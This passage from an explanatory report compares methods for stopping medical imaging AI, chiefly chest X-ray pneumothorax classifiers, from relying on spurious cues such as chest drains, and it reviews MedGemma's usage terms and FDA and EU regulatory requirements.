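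| Group | X-rays | Number if independent | Weight | X-rays kept if the rest are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 120 | 40 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 80 | 160 | 2 | 80 |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 80 | 160 | 2 | 80 |
| Neither | 720 | 640 | 0.89 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 500 |

Before reweighting, 60% of patients with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 10% of those without one. After reweighting, the weighted share is 20% in both groups. A program that detects only drains would have an AUROC of 0.75 on the original data and 0.5 on the weighted data.

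The price is a smaller effective sample, because a few heavily weighted images now have a large influence on the result. The usual formula for the effective number of images is

effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 200 pneumothoraces, this gives 200² / (120 × 0.33² + 80 × 2²), or 120. For all 1,000 images, it gives 818. Discarding images instead of weighting them reduces the sample further. To keep the same shares of pneumothoraces and drains, the hospital would have to discard half its X-rays, including 100 of the 200 with a pneumothorax.

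The loss in effective sample size grows quickly as the cue and the disease become more closely linked. If 195 of the 200 patients with pneumothorax had a drain and only 5 of the other 800 patients did, each of the five pneumothorax patients without a drain would need a weight of 32. The effective number of pneumothorax patients would fall from 200 to about 8. If every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, no weights could make drains and pneumothorax independent.

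Reweighting also depends on accurate drain labels. The drain detector described earlier wrongly flagged about 8% of the images without a drain. At that rate, it would add 58 of the 720 patients with neither condition to the 80 who had a drain but no pneumothorax, and more than 40% of the combined group would be mislabelled.

In experiments by Weng and colleagues, a CNN trained on balanced data barely responded to an added drain, but it was no better at finding pneumothorax in a balanced test set than the one trained with drains in 75% of the pneumothorax cases.

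Some methods choose which images to reweight without needing labels for the spurious cue. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes one called Just Train Twice, which trains a first model, then gives more weight to the images it got wrong in a second round of training. If the first model relied on drains, it would miss many untreated pneumothoraces, which have no drain, and the second round would give them more weight. It would also give more weight to images with wrong labels, which are common in collections labelled by software.

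### Masking and cropping

Software can also remove a cue from an image by covering burned-in text or cropping to the lungs. This works best for cues at the edge of the image. It can't remove a drain that crosses the lung, and covering all the text also removes useful markers of the patient's left and right sides. Cropping doesn't hide which hospital an X-ray came from, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most single regions of an X-ray.

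Boland and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Ahmed and colleagues normalised, cropped and rotated chest X-rays before training a pneumonia classifier. This significantly reduced the influence of biases in the training data, both on images from the same source and on those from elsewhere. Because the steps were tested together, the result doesn't show how much cropping contributed. Another technique, Cutout, covers random parts of the training images so that a network can't depend on any one area. Boland and colleagues warn that this is riskier with medical images than with everyday photographs, because a random patch can completely hide a small lesion.

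*HistoLens* (Sandeep, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of masking to MedGemma. Its software finds the tissue in a microscope image and fills everything else with the tissue's average colour before MedGemma processes the image. On 60 images, the system agreed with expert annotations 86.7% of the time. The fill improved "focus consistency" by 21%, but the paper doesn't define this measure or give the agreement rate without the fill. The fill may therefore make the heatmaps tidier without improving the answers.

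### Finding the cue automatically

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), an early method for contrastive VLMs, looks for spurious cues in parts of an image. It starts with a fine-tuned model and a set of images with known diagnoses but no cue labels. It divides each image into regions, computes a vector for each region and groups similar regions into clusters, one of which might contain pieces of chest drain.

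For each cluster, the software checks whether the model's mistakes trace back to it. It takes the images that contain the cluster and that the model got wrong, and finds the region that best matches the wrong answer. If that region belongs to the cluster in fewer than 25% of the mistakes, the software drops the cluster from the list. It ranks the remaining clusters by a performance gap, which adds up the following quantity over all the diagnoses, ignoring minus signs:

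2 × min(n₁, n₂)/(n₁ + n₂) × (accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images with and without the feature. Suppose a model detects 90% of 60 pneumothoraces with a drain and 60% of 40 without one. Multiplying the weight, 0.8, by the difference, 0.30, gives 0.24. If the model also correctly identifies as healthy 50% of 20 healthy patients with a drain and 90% of 80 without one, that adds 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.16, for a total gap of 0.40. The weighting stops a feature that appears in only two or three images from reaching the top of the list.

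In the second stage, the developers retrain the model with a loss that favours the relevant regions and discourages matches between the spurious ones and the text.

To test the first stage, the researchers built 654 models with a planted cue, such as a red rectangle that appeared with one type of clothing. On average, 61.8% of *RaVL*'s ten top-ranked results matched the planted cue. The paper's headline figure, a 191% improvement over the closest alternative, is less impressive than it sounds because that alternative was random choice, which scored 21.2%. All four established methods scored slightly lower. But where the models had learned the cue most strongly, *RaVL* reached 91.1% and the next-best method 42.0%.

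The second stage improved worst-group accuracy by up to 8.2%. These figures come from tests on handwritten digits, clothing and everyday photographs. For medical models, the only evidence is example images. The method also seems unsuited to some medical cues. A drain is a thin line that may not fill a region of its own, and scanner noise appears in every region, so no cluster would isolate it.

### Learning from an unbiased teacher

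Boland and colleagues use two image classifiers, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from a small set of images that someone has chosen to be free of the spurious cue. The student learns from the full, biased collection, but its loss has a second part that grows when its predictions differ from the teacher's. The difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its common form is

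D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q the student's. Suppose the teacher gives an X-ray with a drain a 60% probability of pneumothorax. If the student gives it 95%, D is 0.56. If the student gives it 65%, D is 0.005. The student therefore pays for the extra confidence that the drain provides.

The researchers apply this comparison at several depths of the two networks, using small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers. Different cues affect different layers, as in their earlier experiments with noise and red squares, so comparing only the final answers could come too late. Comparing intermediate layers worked significantly better in their tests, which covered chest X-rays, skin images and synthetic brain scans. In many cases the student performed about as well as a network trained on unbiased data, including on images from other sources. A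 small teacher could also guide a larger student, which is useful because a large network would overfit a small clean set.

Boland and colleagues recommend the method for cues that are hard to identify in advance. But someone still has to know that the teacher's training images are clean. The researchers knew this in their experiments because they had added the bias to the training data themselves. A hospital that excludes X-rays showing drains might still include images from its usual mix of scanners, and the teacher would pass that cue on.

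Training can also show the network where the disease is. The clearest evidence for drains comes from Rueckel and colleagues' comparison, in which the network trained with an expert-checked outline for every pneumothorax had a much smaller gap between treated and untreated patients. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared outlines with two other kinds of supervision and found that all three moved a network's attention towards the lesion, with matched text working best. But their texts were prompts made from the diagnosis labels, so the comparison doesn't show what full reports would add. Attention on the lesion also doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it.

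### Rewarding a change of answer

Zafar and colleagues trained CORAL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among these remedies, it is the only generative VLM whose training targets its use of the image. During reinforcement learning, the model got 1 point for answering correctly with the real image and another 0.5 if it gave a different answer with a hard negative (a similar image with a different correct answer).

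This penalises ignoring the image, but not necessarily relying on a shortcut. Suppose the real X-ray shows a pneumothorax and a drain. The table gives the reward for three simple models, depending on which X-ray is the hard negative.

| What the model uses | Replacement shows neither | Replacement shows only a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lung | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chest drain | 1.5 | 1 |
| Text only, answering "yes" | 1 | 1 |

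If the replacement image shows neither a drain nor a pneumothorax, a model that detects drains instead of the disease still gets the full reward. Only a replacement showing a drain and no pneumothorax distinguishes this model from one that detects the disease. Choosing replacements similar to the original makes such pairs more likely, but the procedure doesn't require them.

CORAL raised accuracy by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). Three of the four test collections had also supplied training pairs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their questions. Accuracy without any image rose by 16 points, which supports that explanation. Similarity within the training pairs ranged up to 1.00, so some "different" images were almost or exactly the same picture, and the model could get the extra half point for giving the same picture two different answers.

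### Penalising the use of a feature inside the model

Reweighting fails when every pneumothorax in the training data has a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes a method for this case. The researchers trained a linear classifier on vectors from RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder whose parameters they left unchanged. Half of the 1,152 training X-rays showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither. The method then works in four steps:

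1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, breaks the encoder's output into 12,288 features, of which 64 are active at a time.
2. The researchers keep the 120 features that best separate X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes each one and scores from 0 to 10 how spurious it is.
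3. The features that score at least 8 are used to sort another 600 X-rays into those with and without the suspected cue. The average difference between the two groups' vectors gives a direction, v, along which the cue varies.
4. The classifier is trained with a penalty for responding to changes along v.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the simplest version of the new loss is

loss = ordinary loss + λ (w·v)²

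where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example of two models, model B scored pneumothorax as 2e + 3d, where e was the edge of the lung and d the drain. If v points along d, then w·v is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. Reducing the drain's weight from 3 to 1 cuts the penalty to λ, and the weight on the lung edge doesn't affect it. The encoder's vectors still contain the drain, which is useful if another part of the system has to report it.

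When the language model was prompted to look for anything that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax, 38 features scored 8 or more. Besides drains, it found electrocardiogram leads, the black padding at the bottom of the image, and a border with burned-in "portable" or "upright" text and side markers. All of these had helped separate the training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.

Ordinary training on the confounded data gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training on balanced data gave 56.0%, and the best versions of the penalty matched or exceeded this. The researchers describe the result as reaching the ceiling, but 56% is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The test had only 25 patients per group, so 56% corresponds to 14 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 73%. Small differences between the penalty and balanced training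 could therefore easily be due to chance.

The researchers also relied on drain labels more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They didn't give the labels to the language model, but they used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the penalty's settings. In a hospital without drain labels, they would have needed another way to choose those settings.

### Comparing each region with a masked copy

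Developers can also leave the model as it is and change how it generates text. Page (2026) describes category-wise contrastive decoding, a method from the University at Buffalo for writing chest X-ray reports. The system divides the report into eight parts, each covering a region such as the heart or the lungs. For each part, it compares the model's predictions for the full X-ray with those for a copy with that region masked. A finding that is just as likely with the region masked probably comes from patterns the language model learned from text.

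In a common form of contrastive decoding, the software squares each word's probability for the full image, divides the square by the word's probability for the masked image, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose an enlarged heart makes a model more likely to report fluid in the lungs. The probabilities below are invented.

| Lungs | Full image, "edema" | Lungs masked, "edema" | After the contrast, "edema" |
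|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 55% | 70% | 39% |
| Full of fluid | 90% | 70% | 97% |

With clear lungs, the ordinary model would write "edema". The contrast reverses this because the model assigns edema a lower probability when the lungs are visible than when they are not.

Page writes that the method produced more accurate reports than MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad on public collections, but gives no scores. The method is slow because the model makes several passes for every word. It also can't distinguish a sign of disease from a cue in the same region. Masking the lung hides the drain as well, so if the drain raised the probability of "pneumothorax", the contrast would raise it further.

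### Does a model that loses one cue use another?

The main objection to all these remedies is that a model deprived of one spurious cue can use another. In the knee X-ray study, Hill and colleagues tried to remove the cues that let a network predict whether patients drank beer, but they had little success because the images contained so many others. The earlier calculation with 32 reports shows how this can happen. Learning to recognise the pneumothorax helped less once the model had learned the chest tube, because the two overlap. Blocking the tube therefore makes the pneumothorax more useful to learn, but it does the same for any other cue that overlaps with the tube. Chest X-rays contain many other cues. For example, Boland and colleagues cite a study in which networks used electrocardiogram cables to detect atelectasis.

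The knee study is an extreme case, because a knee X-ray contains no sign of beer drinking for the network to learn instead. A collapsed lung is visible on most of the relevant X-rays, so blocking a spurious cue can lead the network to use the collapse itself. This is more likely when the collapse is easy to detect compared with the remaining cues, but the low accuracy after balanced training shows that detecting it can be hard.

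An encoder can also retain a spurious cue by representing it differently. *Shaping & Monitoring* tested this with photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. When the researchers penalised one fixed direction while the encoder was still learning, the encoder came to represent the background along a new direction. Recalculating the direction during training prevented this, and applying the penalty at the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 93% to 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

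LEACE, a method that tries to erase the background from the vectors, produced a more misleading result. At the layer where the researchers applied it, a new linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the background, so a developer who ran only that check would have concluded that the cue was gone. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again two layers later.

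For both reasons, developers need to test a remedy on more than the cue it targets. After balancing for drains, they could swap side markers, compare scanners and test untreated patients separately. The remedies differ in how much developers must know in advance.

| Remedy | Must developers know the cue? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes, for every training image | Enough patients who break the pattern |
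| Masking or cropping | Yes, and its position | A cue that doesn't overlap the disease |
| Just Train Twice | No | Mistakes that come from the cue, not from wrong labels |
| *RaVL* | No | A cue that fills a region of the image |
| Unbiased teacher | Only for the teacher's images | A small set that really is clean |
| CORAL | No | Similar images with different answers |
| Penalty on internal features | Partly | A way to choose the settings |
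| Contrastive decoding | No | The position of each organ |

Methods that don't require identifying a cue in advance are appealing because nobody can list every cue in a hospital's archive. But their developers demonstrated them mostly on cues they had planted or already suspected, so their success on unknown cues is still an assumption.

### What Google requires of MedGemma's users

In the model card for MedGemma version 1, Google states that the model's outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management, and that all of them need independent verification. In its *MedGemma* documentation, which also covers version 1.5, Google describes the model as not yet "clinical-grade" and says developers will probably have to train it further. Google asks for the same level of validation when a developer changes only the prompt, which is sensible given how much the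 prompt's wording affected the results described earlier.

According to the model card, the data for this validation should represent the setting in which the model will be used, including patients' age and sex, their conditions and the imaging devices. Developers should also use data that aren't public, in case the test material was in the model's training data.

Both instructions help, but neither is enough to find a shortcut. A representative sample will contain the hospital's usual link between drains and pneumothorax, so the hospital has to report results for untreated patients separately, and there may be few of them. Suppose it tests the model on 2,000 X-rays, of which 5% show a pneumothorax, and 37% of those have no drain, about the share in the NIH test images. That leaves 37 untreated patients. If the model detects the pneumothorax in 30 of them, its sensitivity is 81%, with a 95%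 confidence interval from about 66% to 91%.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) make developers responsible for complying with the law. They define clinical use as any use in the diagnosis or treatment of patients, including in research. Anyone who distributes MedGemma or a model derived from it must seek any required authorisation from the health regulator and pass the same restrictions on to recipients. Users may not do anything that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. A company that builds a product on MedGemma therefore has to produce the safety evidence, even though it didn't choose the encoder's training data.

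### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, which the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, comes closest to addressing shortcuts. It recommends that developers keep training and test data independent, taking into account patients, image acquisition and site. It also recommends that test plans consider important subgroups and potential confounding factors. These guiding principles don't prescribe a particular test, such as removing a drain from an image.

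Boland and colleagues report that 2023 FDA guidelines call for developers to explain their performance measures, how they will handle newly discovered sources of bias and how they will tell users about them. Approval often also depends on showing that a product is equivalent to an existing one. That comparison could miss a shortcut both products share. If both detect pneumothorax mainly from drains, they will agree on most patients, including the untreated ones they both miss.

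The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about data. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, to reflect the geographical and clinical setting where the system will be used, and to be examined for possible biases. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no minimum number of hospitals, so a developer has to justify how many are enough.

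These duties don't apply yet. Boland and colleagues expected in 2025 that the Act would take effect in 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is meant for regulated products, which include medical devices in the Act as adopted. AI products for diagnosis must already meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation before a device goes on sale.
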